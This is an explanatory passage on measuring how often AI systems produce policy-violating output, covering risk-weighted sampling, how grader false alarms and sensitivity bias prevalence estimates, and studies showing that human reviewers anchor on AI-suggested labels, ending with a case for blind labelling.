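The risk score comes from separate safety models. It affects which items enter the sample but is never used as a label. The constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. A language model then labels the selected items, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. People label a random part of the same sample to measure the language model's error rates.

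In three policy areas, this sampling found 6 to 11.4 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual violation rates confidential, so they used a simulation to measure the effect on precision. With 10,000 labels and a true rate of about 0.5%, using the risk score made the range of estimates 46% narrower.

Relying too heavily on the risk score widened the range. When the simulation raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score because a few low-scoring items represented so many others that they dominated the result. A less accurate risk score did not bias the estimate but made the range up to 63% wider.

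The sampling weights do not correct the grader's own mistakes. Dobi and colleagues show that false alarms are the main source of error when violations are rare. The values in the table come from their formula, applied to a policy that 0.1% of views violate.

| False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Measured rate | Error relative to true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.09% | −10% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.05% | −50% |
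| 0.1% | 90% | 0.19% | +90% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.15% | +50% |

If about one output in a thousand is a violation, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a false alarm rate of one in a thousand will be wrong about roughly half of the violations it flags. Missed violations cannot lower the measured rate by more than 100%, but the relative error from false alarms grows without limit as violations become rarer. Lower sensitivity can bring the measured rate closer to the true rate, because misses offset some of the false alarms.

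For this reason, Dobi and colleagues choose grader instructions that minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set level. They apply the Rogan–Gladen formula only when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the grader's disagreement with humans is large enough to look like a real trend. Humans mostly check items that turn out to be harmless, since the false alarm rate can only be measured on these.

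A grader tuned in this way could be the wrong choice for a system that has to catch dangerous replies. In one policy area, a majority vote of three model runs had a false alarm rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, but its sensitivity was five points lower. That trade suits Pinterest, which uses these labels only to measure prevalence and never to remove content.

### Labels made with the grader's answer in view

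Even a well-chosen sample is a poor check if reviewers see the grader's answer before they give their own. In *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of AI assistants for detecting anomalies, experts saw the grader's score and explanation for each of 370 answers and agreed with the grader in 93.8% of cases. *RobustMAD* acknowledges that scoring without this information would have reduced the risk of anchoring, or staying close to the first answer one sees, but considered it too laborious. The experts had not worked on the questions, but that does not prevent anchoring.

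*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 paid online workers. Five people labelled each of 200 quotations from community conversations about health and vaccines, choosing from a list of themes. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Without suggestions, the majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. With suggestions, the overlap was 81–87%, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. The overlap roughly doubled even when people were told that the suggestions came from AI.

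The researchers then used each set of human labels to evaluate GPT-4. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels people gave after seeing its suggestions, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases. The effect was especially large for a rare label, which marked quotations where speakers based their decisions on data. The majority of unaided labelers applied it to four quotations, while the majority of assisted labelers applied it to 19.

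The suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked, so some assisted labels could be better than the unaided ones. The task was also subjective, and experts might be harder to influence. But the experiment shows that agreement can rise steeply without any improvement in the grader.

AI assistance also influences people on more objective tasks. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts under the correct section of German law. When an AI assistant suggested one section with a reason, people chose correctly 86.7% of the time if the suggestion was right and 46.0% if it was wrong. Another version gave arguments for and against several sections without recommending any. With that version, people chose correctly 82.0% of the time if its arguments favoured the correct section and 74.0% if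 they favoured a wrong one. This made people much less vulnerable to the AI's mistakes, though they took longer to decide.

Reviewers also seem to catch some errors much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the rules to spot. No group worked without suggestions, so the low detection rate may reflect the difficulty of the task as well as trust in the AI. People who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong answers. So did people who had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, which suggests that a review form should not make disagreeing with the grader more work than agreeing.

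Showing reviewers a model's output can still be worthwhile when the aim is better decisions. At Google, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content using Large Language Models*, highlighted words that a model had flagged as relevant to a possible violation. Reviewers' sensitivity rose by nine percentage points and their precision by 11. The study compared two periods among volunteer reviewers, so other changes may have contributed. The researchers also warn that such help can bias people towards agreeing with the model.

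More accurate human labels may still depend on the grader's labels. In the two-stage example, if a reviewer trusts the grader's "harmless" label and passes the one harmful output in the unflagged sample, the estimated sensitivity rises from 62% to 100%.

The remedy is blind labelling. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of AI security incidents, defines this as recording the human judgement before the person sees the machine's answer, so that the classifier's mistakes don't carry over into the human labels. Hiding the machine's label is not enough if flagged and unflagged outputs arrive in separate batches, because reviewers can infer the label from the batch. Reviewers in the two-stage example should therefore receive all 2,500 outputs in one shuffled list. They can look at the grader's reasons afterwards to resolve disagreements,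 as long as the developer keeps their first answers and uses those to measure the grader's errors.
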